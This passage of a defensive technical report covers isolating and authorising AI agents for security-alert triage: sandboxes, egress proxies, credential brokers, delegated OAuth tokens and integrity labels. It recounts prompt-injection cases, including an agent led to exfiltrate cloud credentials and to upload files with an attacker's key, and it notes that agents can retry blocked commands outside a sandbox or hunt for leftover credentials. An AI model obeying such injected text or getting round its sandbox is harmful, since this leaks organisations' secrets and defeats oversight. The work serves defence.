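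It is difficult to install everything an agent will need in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 recorded sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent needed new packages after its first step. An operator can install extra packages in the sandbox beforehand or let the agent download them as needed, which requires network access.

Designers must also choose whether to put the whole agent in the sandbox or only the commands it runs. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes tools that leave the agent outside and run every command in a sandbox that can reach only permitted folders and hosts. Anthropic's desktop agent originally ran entirely inside its virtual machine, but any start-up failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the controlling software out. This arrangement is easier to operate, but it isolates commands reliably only if the software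 outside cannot make exceptions. Claude Code can retry a blocked command without the sandbox unless an administrator disables the option, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval may be enough to let a command run outside it.

### Controlling where data can go

A sandbox with an open network connection protects the host but not the data inside the sandbox. Egress control usually relies on a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Anthropic's documentation describes the following sequence for Claude Code on Linux:

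1. The command starts with no network connection of its own. It can reach only the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy for a host by name. Programs that cannot use a proxy, including most database drivers, fail at this point even if the host is permitted.
3. The proxy compares the name with lists of allowed and denied hosts. If the name is on neither list, the proxy waits for a decision or, under a strict setting, refuses.
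4. The proxy looks up the numeric address behind the name. It refuses names that lead only to the machine itself or to the local address where cloud machines fetch their settings, which may include credentials.
5. The proxy opens the connection and relays the traffic.

The proxy has to do the lookup because a lookup can carry data. A program could put a stolen password into the domain name it looks up, and the attacker's name server would receive it. An attacker who controls a permitted name could also change its address after the check. Wang and Zheng's sandbox prevents this by looking up each name once, at the start, and keeping the address.

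Even a correct list of permitted hosts leaves gaps. Most traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the host name the program supplied but not the request that follows. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different host behind it. A bigger problem is that an attacker can have an account on a permitted service, which may have millions of customers. If the list includes a code-sharing site, an agent can upload a company's files to the attacker's account there.

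Instructions hidden in a file similarly led Anthropic's desktop agent to upload other files to Anthropic's own service with an attacker's key. The company concluded that allowing a domain allows every function available there. Its proxy now rejects requests to the service unless they carry the session's own token. To enforce finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a site but not uploads, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, which requires the sandbox to trust a certificate the proxy uses.

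### Keeping credentials outside

Any code in a sandbox can read a credential stored there, and anyone who obtains the credential can use it from another machine, possibly for months. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 repetitions.

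A *credential broker* keeps the credential out of the agent's reach. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design in which each job runs in its own microVM, with a placeholder where the credential would be. When a request leaves the microVM, a proxy on the host checks the destination and puts the real credential in one specified part of the request. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read. It also deletes the credential from responses, since a server might send it back into the microVM.

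GitHub also keeps the tokens for its agents' language models in a separate proxy, according to its *Under the hood* (2026). The company adds that agents without secrets are less useful, because work on code requires broad access to tools and project files. A credential can also be attached to a single resource. In Anthropic's hosted agents, software connects the sandbox to a code repository during set-up, and Anthropic says the agent can then send and fetch code without handling the token.

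A broker must read the traffic it changes, so a single broker may handle the credentials of every agent in a company. It deserves at least as much testing as the sandbox. Across Anthropic's products, a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed, while the established isolation software did not.

### Customers, sessions, agents and memory

Hosted services run many customers' sandboxes on the same hardware, and a security provider may run one triage system for several clients. Sandboxes that start from the same packaged software can share the host's copies of those files. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), gVisor does not necessarily make private copies, which leaves customers open to attacks that infer information from timing. gVisor's *Resource Model* also acknowledges that these attacks remain possible with such sharing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks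 between customers, so their comparison does not show which boundary suits a shared service. Separate hosts are safer for clients with sensitive logs. A saved memory copy should contain only software, because any client's logs in it would also be in every sandbox restored from it.

Each session for a client should start with no data from earlier sessions and leave none behind. Stored memory works against this because it is meant to carry data between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection in a memory file, or in a folder that stays attached between sessions, returns every time the agent starts. The company expects classifiers that check stored text at start-up to become more common. A simpler option for a triage system is to keep no memory of alerts except notes written by analysts, stored separately for each client.

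Dividing a job among several agents isolates them only if their environments differ. Claude Code's subagents share one process and one sandbox configuration with the agent that starts them. Wang and Zheng recommend stages with different restrictions, because it is dangerous to combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. One stage reads the outside text without network access, and that text never reaches the stage that has network access. False information can still pass between stages, however. Anthropic points out that a main agent may trust a subagent's report more than the web page it is based on, merely because the report came from inside the system.

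Agents also need to be separate from the storage that holds their logs, as the joint guidance recommends. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the software that calls the model runs apart from the sandbox. The service records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log. Code in the sandbox can then crash or damage its surroundings without destroying the log.

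### What outside programs read later

An agent can cause damage outside its sandbox without escaping it, by writing a file that an outside program later acts on. Many programs automatically run instructions from files in a project folder. An agent allowed to write only to that folder could add a command to one of those files, and the developer's tools would later run it with the developer's full access. The sandbox boundary therefore has to cover any files that programs outside the sandbox will read.

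Anthropic applies this principle by blocking writes to a list of such files, even inside folders that the agent may otherwise change. The list includes shell start-up files, editor settings, scripts that run when someone saves a version of the code, and Claude Code's own configuration. Permission rules cannot exempt these files, so the only way to lift the block is to turn off file isolation entirely. A fixed list cannot cover the files of every program a company uses. If the agent can edit a file that tells Docker what to run, and Docker runs outside the sandbox, the agent can use that file to run its own code outside the sandbox.

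For the triage system, the summary is the file that leaves the sandbox. If the analyst's console displays images linked in the summary, the analyst's browser will fetch them, and an image's address can carry data from the alert, so the console should display summaries as plain text. Records kept for investigators pose the same risk when an AI tool reads them. When Anthropic staff posted the prompt from the February exercise in an internal chat, a colleague noticed that some of the company's agents read that chat.

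### An isolation plan for the triage system

In the original design, the agentic model, which can disconnect computers, reads both the alert and the summary, so text written by an outsider can reach it. The plan below puts ordinary software between the two models and keeps the alert's text away from the agentic one.

| Part | Reads | Can reach | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup software | The alert | SIEM, asset list, threat-report service | Read-only, for those three |
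| Analytic part | One alert and its lookup results | The model service, through a proxy | None |
| Checking software | The analytic part's output | The analyst's console; the agentic part's input | None |
| Agentic part | Alert number, computer name and type, a verdict from a fixed list | The model service, through a proxy; the broker | None |
| Broker | Requests to disconnect a computer | The service that manages the company's computers | Disconnection only |

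The system runs the analytic part in a new gVisor sandbox or microVM for each alert and destroys the sandbox or microVM afterwards. This adds 100 or 200 ms, which hardly matters compared with the time a model takes to write a summary. The proxy to the model service accepts only requests that use the company's own account, and it adds the key itself. The lookup software, not the model, determines what is sent to the threat-report service, so an injected instruction cannot hide data in a query.

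The analytic part returns a form with a verdict and a free-text summary. The checking software rejects any verdict not on the list of allowed verdicts, and it takes the computer's name from the SIEM's record so that the model cannot substitute another. It sends the free text only to the analyst.

The agentic part can run in an ordinary container because it never executes code that a model wrote. If the team lets it write scripts to examine logs, it should get a microVM too. The broker checks each request against the alert that started it, and holds requests to disconnect servers until an analyst approves them. Software around the two models sends records to a log store that neither model's environment can reach.

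GitHub's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which agents that work on code projects run with read-only permissions and a separate job examines their proposed changes and blocks suspicious ones. The triage plan is stricter about what passes between its parts, so the agentic part decides with less information and will handle unusual alerts worse than a model that could read everything. The team has to send those alerts to an analyst.

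Even under this plan, the agentic part can become a confused deputy, because the verdict still depends on text that an outsider wrote. If a planted log entry causes the analytic part to classify a healthy laptop as compromised, the request passes every check in the plan and an employee loses the use of the laptop. gVisor's developers write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but it does not check whether the agent has a good reason to use the access that the team gave it.

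## How agents get an identity and limited permissions

The broker in the triage plan approves or rejects each request to disconnect a computer. To do this well, it needs information about which agent made the request, which person the agent is acting for and what the task requires. Whether that information is available depends on how the company gave the agent access.

### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

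The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes this as a common pattern. The agent then has all of the employee's permissions, including those unrelated to its job, and other systems record its actions as the employee's. An agent that runs on someone's laptop under their account has the same problems, even if nobody gave it a password.

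A shared service account, meant for software instead of a person, at least separates the agents' actions from the staff's. But the account needs permissions for all of the agents' tasks, so each agent has more permissions than it needs. Such accounts often rely on a static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. NIST objects that these keys give broad access to a service and don't prove anyone's identity.

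With its own identity, an agent can have its own permissions and its own entries in the log.

| Arrangement | Permissions | Who appears in the log | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Everything the employee may do | The employee | Lock the account, which also stops the employee's work |
| Shared service account | Everything any of its agents needs | The account | Replace the key, which stops every agent that uses it |
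| Own identity | What the team grants this agent | The agent, and the person it acts for if the system records the delegation | Disable this identity |

When customers set up an agent in Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security teams, they can create a dedicated identity for it or connect an existing user account. According to Microsoft's *Agents overview*, the agent inherits the account's access while it is active, and dedicated identities are currently available only for agents that Microsoft built. Other agents therefore have to run under a user account. A reasonable substitute for a dedicated identity is a user account that belongs to no person. For its phishing triage agent, Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions and a recognisable display name. Microsoft also says that staff who monitor the agent need at least the same permissions as the agent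 to oversee it.

### Creating and removing identities

Companies already use a standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) to create, update and remove employees' accounts across many services. When someone leaves, one change in the company's directory can close all of their accounts. Companies need to manage agents' accounts the same way, because a forgotten agent may keep its access for years.

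*AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record type for agents. Each record contains a unique name, a display name, a description, a list of owners and a switch that marks the agent as active or inactive. Agents can also belong to groups, which give them permissions. The proposal has two weaknesses for a security team. The list of owners is optional, although agents without an owner are the most likely to remain after they are no longer needed. Each service also decides what "inactive" means, so the team has to test whether the switch ends open sessions.

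*SCIM Agent Governance* (2026), a companion proposal, distinguishes reversible suspension from permanent removal. It also lets a team freeze an agent during an investigation while preserving the evidence, and set the period for which the agent should operate. Both documents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts often lapse, as Abbey and Cohen's earlier SCIM proposal, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), did in April 2026.

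### One request, step by step

Suppose an analyst suspects that an intruder controls a laptop. The analyst opens a ticket for it and asks the triage agent to disconnect it. The agent reaches the disconnection tool through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, combine existing standards into a sequence much like this one:

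1. The agent gets an identity. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, gives it a name such as `spiffe://company/soc/triage-agent`. An identity service checks the software and the environment it runs in, then issues a credential that soon expires. The credential goes to the broker, because the model must never have access to it.
2. The analyst consents. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. The analyst signs in to the company's *authorisation server*, which issues access in the form of tokens, and approves the request. The server returns a code, and the broker proves its own identity to exchange the code for an access token.
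3. The broker trades this token for a narrower one. It submits the analyst's token as the *subject* and the agent's credential as the *actor*, and specifies the tool and the laptop. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this procedure, also known as RFC 8693.
4. The broker calls the disconnection tool through MCP and attaches the new token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.
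5. The MCP server asks the policy decision point whether this agent may disconnect this laptop for this analyst. A specification called AuthZEN gives such questions a standard form. If the answer is yes, the MCP server uses a separate token to call the service that manages the company's computers.

RFC 8693 makes the actor in the third step optional, so it is easy to leave out. Without it, the authorisation server can issue only an *impersonation* token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the analyst. The company then can't tell which of them took an action, just as if the agent had borrowed the analyst's login. A *delegation* token names both parties, and issuing one requires the agent's credential as well as the analyst's token.

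A delegated token for this request could look like this, with shortened names in place of full addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "device-tools",
  "sub": "analyst-17",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company/soc/triage-agent" },
  "client_id": "soc-broker",
  "scope": "device:isolate",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "device", "identifier": "LT-2041" }
  ],
  "iat": 1796464800,
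  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the company's authorisation server, which also signs the token so that recipients can detect changes |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the only server that should accept the token |
| `sub` | The subject, here the analyst whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The actor, here the agent |
| `client_id` | The software that requested the token |
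| `scope` | The kind of action allowed |
| `authorization_details` | The one computer to which the action may apply |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here 10:00 and 10:15 UTC on 5 December 2026 |

The drafts disagree about which field should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* puts the requesting software, the authorising person and the actor in three separate fields, as the sample does. Separate fields suit the triage system better because one broker may request tokens for several agents, and `client_id` would then name the broker every time. Until the IETF settles the question, an investigator who searches for an agent in only one field may miss actions from products that record the agent in another.

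### How far the standards have got

A product can support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without controlling access. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the specification current since July, makes authorisation optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow the OAuth procedure if they use authorisation. Servers that run as a local program should take credentials from their environment, usually settings passed to the program when it starts. As Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains, the credential can be an API key, which the agent's own commands may be able to read.

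Where authorisation applies, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids it to pass a token on to the services behind it. A malicious server therefore gains little from a token that an agent sends it, because other servers should reject that token. The July revision also covers agents that connect to many servers. Clients, the programs that connect to MCP servers, must now check which authorisation server sent a response if the response names one, and they may not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another (Tabata, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026).

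*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a separate MCP extension from June that lets a company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins, centrally grant access to approved servers. This suits a security operations centre, where the team should decide which tools an agent can use. But a central grant can't show that an analyst approved a particular disconnection, so the team needs other evidence of that approval.

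IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which gives the background to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, concludes that the standards exist and companies only have to combine them. This is largely right for the first four steps of the request, which use SPIFFE, OAuth and token exchange. It is less convincing for approval in the middle of a task and for long chains of agents, where several drafts propose additions to the standards. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the Kasselman draft under a new name in September 2026, so the draft may change considerably before it becomes a standard.

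NIST's agent identity project is also at an early stage. Its concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the responses but still describes the project as a potential one.

### The overlap rule

With the user, the agent and the task all identified, the policy decision point can apply one rule. The agent may do only what all three allow:

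E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the agent's ceiling (the most it may do for anyone), T is what the task requires, and E is the *effective permission*, the set of actions left over.

Suppose the analyst may disconnect 4,000 computers, and the security team has limited the agent to the company's 3,500 workstations, all among those 4,000. The overlap of U and A is therefore the 3,500 workstations. The ticket is for one laptop, LT-2041, and allows 15 minutes, so the token covers only that laptop for that time.

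If an injected instruction makes the agent ask for LT-2042, the request fails because the ticket does not name that computer. A request for the payroll server fails even if the ticket names it, because the agent's permission ceiling excludes servers. A junior analyst who may disconnect only 200 computers cannot use the agent to disconnect any others. The overlap prevents the kind of confused deputy problem in which a user uses a program's higher privileges.

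A stranger's log entry can still mislead the analyst into opening a ticket for a healthy laptop. The team must also keep the model from changing T. If the agent can open or edit tickets, an attacker who controls its output can reach all 3,500 workstations by opening or editing tickets one at a time.

Current products implement part of the rule. Microsoft already limits an application acting on behalf of a user to the permissions that both have, which Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls the effective permission. Microsoft's *Permissions overview* gives the example of an application that has permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom, but can read only the files that Tom can.

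The tool for disconnecting computers also needs a permission, Machine.Isolate, according to Microsoft's *Isolate machine*. If the tool uses a token obtained with a user's credentials, that user must also have access to the device and a role that allows such actions. Machine.Isolate doesn't specify which computers the tool may disconnect, so the triage system's own broker has to enforce the ticket's limit.

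The rule needs to change when no user is present, such as when the SIEM starts the agent overnight, because U is missing. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* says that delegated access is usually a poor choice for such automation. The agent can obtain a token on its own behalf instead, but then only A and T limit it, so the team should set tighter limits for unattended work, such as allowing actions only on ordinary laptops. Saving the on-call analyst's token for overnight use would nominally restore U, but the log would then attribute the agent's actions to an analyst who was not involved.

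### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Three established ways of expressing permissions suit different parts of the overlap. *Role-based* access control attaches permissions to a job. Microsoft's *Create and manage roles for role-based access control* describes how an administrator of its security product defines a role, assigns it to a group of users and then gives the role access to a group of devices. Roles are easy to review and work well for U, which changes only when someone changes jobs. They are too coarse for T, because creating a role for each ticket would be impractical.

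*Attribute-based* access control uses rules about properties. For example, a rule might let the triage agent disconnect a device if it is a workstation and an open ticket names it. Booth and colleagues are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard of this type, partly because it can update policies in response to events. Closing a ticket could then immediately end the agent's permission to disconnect the device. Like the policy of requiring approval only for servers, this rule depends on a correct asset list.

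*Capability-based* access control relies on tokens like the ones Hardy proposed, and the sample token works much like a capability for one laptop. Such tokens are vulnerable to theft. An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs the key as well. The triage system can combine the three methods by using roles to set the analyst's rights, an attribute rule to cap the agent's rights and a capability-like token to grant access for the task.

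### When nobody knows what the agent will need

The overlap rule is harder to apply to an agent that investigates intrusions freely, because it may need a mailbox first, then firewall logs, then a server nobody anticipated. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each step, so a misconfigured permission may do more damage than in an ordinary service account. Even an agent with strict permissions may look for leftover credentials or exploit flaws to get around its limits, according to NIST.

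One approach is to set new permissions for each task. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the agent's assignment into a list of permissions before the agent requests any, but their draft doesn't cover this translation, which is the hardest part. If the model writes the list, an instruction hidden in material it has read can make it add permissions. It is safer for the team to write a template for each type of ticket. A phishing ticket could allow the agent to read one mailbox, and a malware ticket could allow it to read one computer's logs and disconnect that computer. Researchers have built tools such as Progent and AC4A to enforce limits on what an agent does.

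Templates cover familiar incidents. For others, a team can use *just-in-time elevation*, which grants an extra permission when the need arises and removes it soon afterwards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a procedure for granting the permission. The server refuses a request and lists the missing permissions, and the client requests a new token from the authorisation server and tries again. MCP recommends that the new request include all the permissions the client requested earlier, so that it does not lose any it still needs. An agent that started with access to a mailbox and later needed firewall logs then has access to both, and its token gains permissions as the investigation continues. MCP does not require this, so a team can instead issue a separate short-lived token for each extra action and leave the original token unchanged.

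A person usually has to approve elevated permissions for consequential actions. Microsoft, for example, states that certain actions by Security Copilot agents need approval from a user or administrator. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. The authorisation server has to ask the person directly, for example through a phone notification, and issue a token only if they agree. Otherwise, a compromised agent could falsely report that someone had clicked. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for such notifications is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

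The main objection to human approval is fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which intruders with a stolen password send login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission similarly trains its users to accept. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, which is consistent with this concern. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves almost everything is likely to miss the rare request that should be refused. The log would then show a valid approval for an action the user hadn't properly considered.

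Analysts have more time to read each approval prompt when there are fewer of them. If the triage agent wants to disconnect 40 laptops and two servers in a day, and the team has approved laptop disconnections in advance, analysts see two prompts instead of 42. The prompt should take the computer's name, owner and purpose from the asset list, because the agent's explanation may repeat an attacker's text. For a server, approval grants a one-time exception to the agent's permission ceiling. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a whole series of steps beforehand. These are useful only if software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

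None of these replies lets a team predict what an unusual investigation will require. A practical compromise is to give the agent wide read access inside a sandbox that lets little data out, and to require a separate, narrowly scoped token for each action that changes something. The remaining risk is a data leak, which the sandbox's egress control has to contain.

### Chains of sub-agents

An agent may give part of its work to other agents. Permissions should then only shrink along the chain. The overlap rule ensures this if it takes the parent's effective permission as the starting point:

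E(child) = E(parent) ∩ A(child) ∩ T(subtask)

A sub-agent's permissions are the intersection of its parent's permissions and another set, so it can never do more than its parent. Suppose an investigating agent may read the logs of LT-2041 and disconnect it. The agent can give a sub-agent permission to read the logs for five minutes, but not to disconnect LT-2041. If the logs contain an injected instruction, the sub-agent that reads them cannot disconnect anything.

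However, the top agent must then have every permission that any of its sub-agents will need, which makes it the most valuable one to attack. A team can avoid this by having the authorisation server grant each agent its permissions directly, based on the ticket, so that the top agent passes on requests and results but not permissions.

RFC 8693 tokens can record a chain of delegation, but the standard does not ensure that permissions narrow along the chain. Each earlier actor is nested inside the `act` field of the actor that followed it. RFC 8693 requires the recipient to base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The authorisation server therefore has to check at every exchange that the new token is no broader than the old one. Under the same rule, a tool should not refuse a request merely because an earlier agent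 in the chain reads web pages, although a security team might well want it to.

The chain may also be unreliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across successive exchanges. It proposes six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Disclosing less protects information about a company's internal systems but gives investigators less information.

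A request may also pass through several programs within a single tool. For this case, Kasselman and colleagues recommend *transaction tokens*, each tied to the details of one request, so a thief who found one in a log file could not use it to disconnect a different computer.

### Taking permissions back

Revoking a token does not automatically revoke the tokens a program obtained with it. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the company disables the analyst's account at 10:05, the sample token remains formally valid until 10:15. The policy decision point can still refuse requests made with it, but only if it checks the analyst's current status.

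Short token lifetimes give less protection if every exchange starts a new full lifetime. A program could exchange a 15-minute token just before it expired and do the same with the second token, and the third would then expire almost 45 minutes after the first was issued. The authorisation server should therefore never let a new token expire later than the token it replaces. It should also never give an agent that can disconnect computers a *refresh token*, which lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

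For faster revocation, a tool can check with the authorisation server that a token is still active each time it receives one. This adds a delay and makes every action depend on that server. Alternatively, the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, can notify tools when someone disables an account or suspects theft. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using the affected tokens without undue delay. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the problem. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* can examine alerts about suspicious access to a program's identity token. A team should send those alerts to a person, because a triage agent could otherwise review the theft of its own credentials.

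If an intruder takes over the triage agent, the team should deactivate its identity, cancel its tokens and stop its sandbox, while preserving the evidence. Computers that the agent has disconnected stay off the network until someone reconnects them. The agent's token should not include permission to reconnect them, because an intruder could use it to bring an infected laptop back online.

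## How the origins of inputs and outputs are tracked

A valid token shows that the triage agent may disconnect a laptop, but not what led the agent to ask. If the reason was a sentence that a stranger sent to a web server, the team needs provenance to find out. The word covers three different mechanisms:

- *Integrity labels* travel with data while the system runs and mark how far to trust its source. Software can block an action because of a label.
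- *Lineage records* link a result to the data and steps behind it, so that an investigator can explain the result afterwards.
- *Supply-chain evidence* concerns the system's own parts, such as who built a software package or released a model.

A buyer should find out which kinds of provenance a product records. Lineage records don't prevent a wrongful disconnection, and a model with flawless supply-chain evidence can still read a poisoned log entry.

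### Labels that can block an action

The simplest scheme labels data as trusted or untrusted and gives each output the label of its least trusted input. Kenneth Biba worked out this rule for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Under Biba's *low-water mark* policy, a program drops to the integrity level of the least trusted data it has read, and from then on it may change only data at or below that level. Under the *strict integrity* policy, which people now usually mean by "the Biba model", a program keeps its level and may not read anything below it.

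*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave a general rule for combining labels, mainly to protect secrecy. Any two labels have one combined label, called their *join* and written ⊔. The result of a calculation gets the join of its inputs' labels, whatever the calculation does with those inputs. This rule suits language models well because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt shaped a reply.

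*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to agents. Software around the model labels every message and tool result, and gives the model's reply the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. The software makes a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are labelled as trusted.

In the triage system's original design, the analytic part reads an alert, which contains text from outsiders, and an entry from the asset list, which colleagues maintain. The label of the summary is therefore:

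untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

The agentic part reads the summary, so its request to disconnect the laptop is also untrusted. The software blocks the request and passes the case to an analyst. The main advantage of labels over filters that look for suspicious text is that the software does not have to detect an injected instruction. The disadvantage is that it also blocks the request when the alert is genuine and the agent is right.

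In the design by Costa and colleagues, a label can cover a whole tool result or a single field. For example, a SIEM record could have a timestamp labelled trusted, because the company's own software wrote it, and a username labelled untrusted. Ordinary software can then use the timestamp by itself, but the distinction is lost once both fields are in the same prompt.

The response to a label can also vary by tool. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can keep calling tools after it reads an untrusted page, and the software stops it with an error only if it tries to write to a protected destination. After reading an alert, a triage model could look up a computer in the asset list but not disconnect the computer.

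The same mechanism can protect secrets. If analysts A, B and C may read one log, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. This rule only partly answers Booth and colleagues' question about who may see an agent's combined answer, because a combination can be more sensitive than its parts. A list of unpatched servers and a network map are each useful to an intruder, but an intruder with both can work out a route to those servers.

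Labels are also less effective at tracking influence that passes through a decision instead of copied data. Denning called this *implicit flow*. Suppose *b* starts at 1 and a program sets it to 0 if *a* is 0. Anyone who sees *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Similarly, if an agent reads a confidential log and then decides which of two outside services to query, the choice reveals something about the log.

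Costa and colleagues exclude implicit flows from their confidentiality guarantee because blocking them would rule out too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this exclusion makes the guarantee weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they normally are in a language model.

### When nearly everything is untrusted

Outsiders can influence almost all the data in a security operations centre. They choose the contents of web requests, the subject lines of emails and the names of files they send. Published threat reports come from other organisations, some of them unknown to the team. An intruder who controls a laptop can name programs on it and may be able to alter what it reports. Under the strict rule, nearly every summary is untrusted, so the agentic part can never act alone and the label does not help an analyst tell alerts apart.

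Biba's 1977 MITRE report calls the behaviour of the low-water mark policy "rather disagreeable", because a program that reads one low-integrity source can lose the right to change data it needs, and only a restart restores that right. For an AI agent, a restart means a new session with an empty prompt. If the labels on stored data can also fall, careless use eventually reduces every program and file to the lowest level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the modern version of this problem label explosion.

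In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better arrangement of agents can help. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, usually divided among five agents, without a language model. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, which spread to any agent that received labelled data. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

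With four labelled calls, relaying messages through a central agent lost about five percentage points more than letting agents communicate directly wherever their tasks required it. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss, as did using more agents, but no arrangement eliminated it. In some arrangements, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

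The labels in this simulation marked secrets, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule. Rearranging agents would help a SOC less than it helped in the simulation, because a SOC has few trusted sources to keep separate. If all 20 calls return text that an outsider could have written, the loss is 100% in every arrangement.

Another technique keeps untrusted text out of the prompt of the model that makes the decisions. Costa and colleagues' software can store a tool result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. An agent could then attach an alert's text to a ticket without reading it. CaMeL, another system that researchers have tested, takes its sequence of steps from trusted input. This approach works when the right steps are the same whatever the data contains. In triage, however, whether to disconnect a laptop depends on the alert, so a person or a program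 has to read it.

### Letting narrow values through

A useful system therefore needs a controlled way to raise a label's trust level, called *endorsement*. Systems usually do this by accepting only narrow values that software can check. In the version by Costa and colleagues, a separate model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the software lets it generate only answers in a fixed form. The label records that form as well as the trust level, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text.

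The limit comes from how much information each form can carry. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

| Output | Most it can carry | Check by ordinary software | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | The answer is one of the two | The wrong answer |
| Verdict from a list of four | 2 bits | The verdict is on the list | The wrong verdict |
| IPv4 network address | 32 bits | The format is valid, and the address appears in the firewall's record of the event | A block on a legitimate address from the same record |
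| Free-text summary | No fixed limit | None that is reliable | A misled analyst, or an injected instruction for the next model |

The isolation plan for the triage system already works this way, since the analytic part can pass only a verdict from a fixed list to the agentic part. But the verdict can still be wrong, and even one wrong bit is enough to disconnect a healthy laptop or leave a compromised one connected. The attacker can also try again with every alert. A cap on automatic disconnections, such as ten laptops an hour, would limit the damage from many planted entries.

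The team should write the endorsement rule in advance, because an alert's author may influence a model that decides which values to endorse after reading the alert. A good rule requires evidence that the attacker probably does not control. For example, the verdict "compromised" might count only if the network's own sensors recorded a connection to a known malicious server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, could justify less restrictive labels. That is riskier for logs, because a signature shows which sensor produced a record, but an attacker may still have typed the username in it.

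Software can also work out which inputs influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, a method that *Agent libOS* (2026) calls permissive analysis. A triage system could use a simpler version and request a second verdict based only on the asset list and the network sensors' measurements. If the second verdict is also "compromised", no text from the alert affected that verdict. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that running a model several times makes such methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly. One extra model call before a disconnection is probably fast enough, but a call for every field of every alert may take too long.

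An analyst can also endorse a value. *Agent libOS* uses narrow approvals to control the release of data, and endorsements could be limited in the same way. Each approval works once, for one actor, one destination and one exact payload, and depends on the versions of the sources. In the triage system, an approval based on one summary should lapse if new log entries change that summary before the agent acts.

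Biba also described two milder policies. Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything but has to validate what it reads. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but a language model cannot reliably validate text that may contain instructions. The other policy blocks nothing and only records the lowest integrity level that could have influenced each file. This would be a sensible first step for a SOC. Analysts would see which verdicts rest on outsiders' text, and before deciding whether to enforce a strict rule, the team could count how many past disconnections it would have blocked.

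### Lineage for one alert

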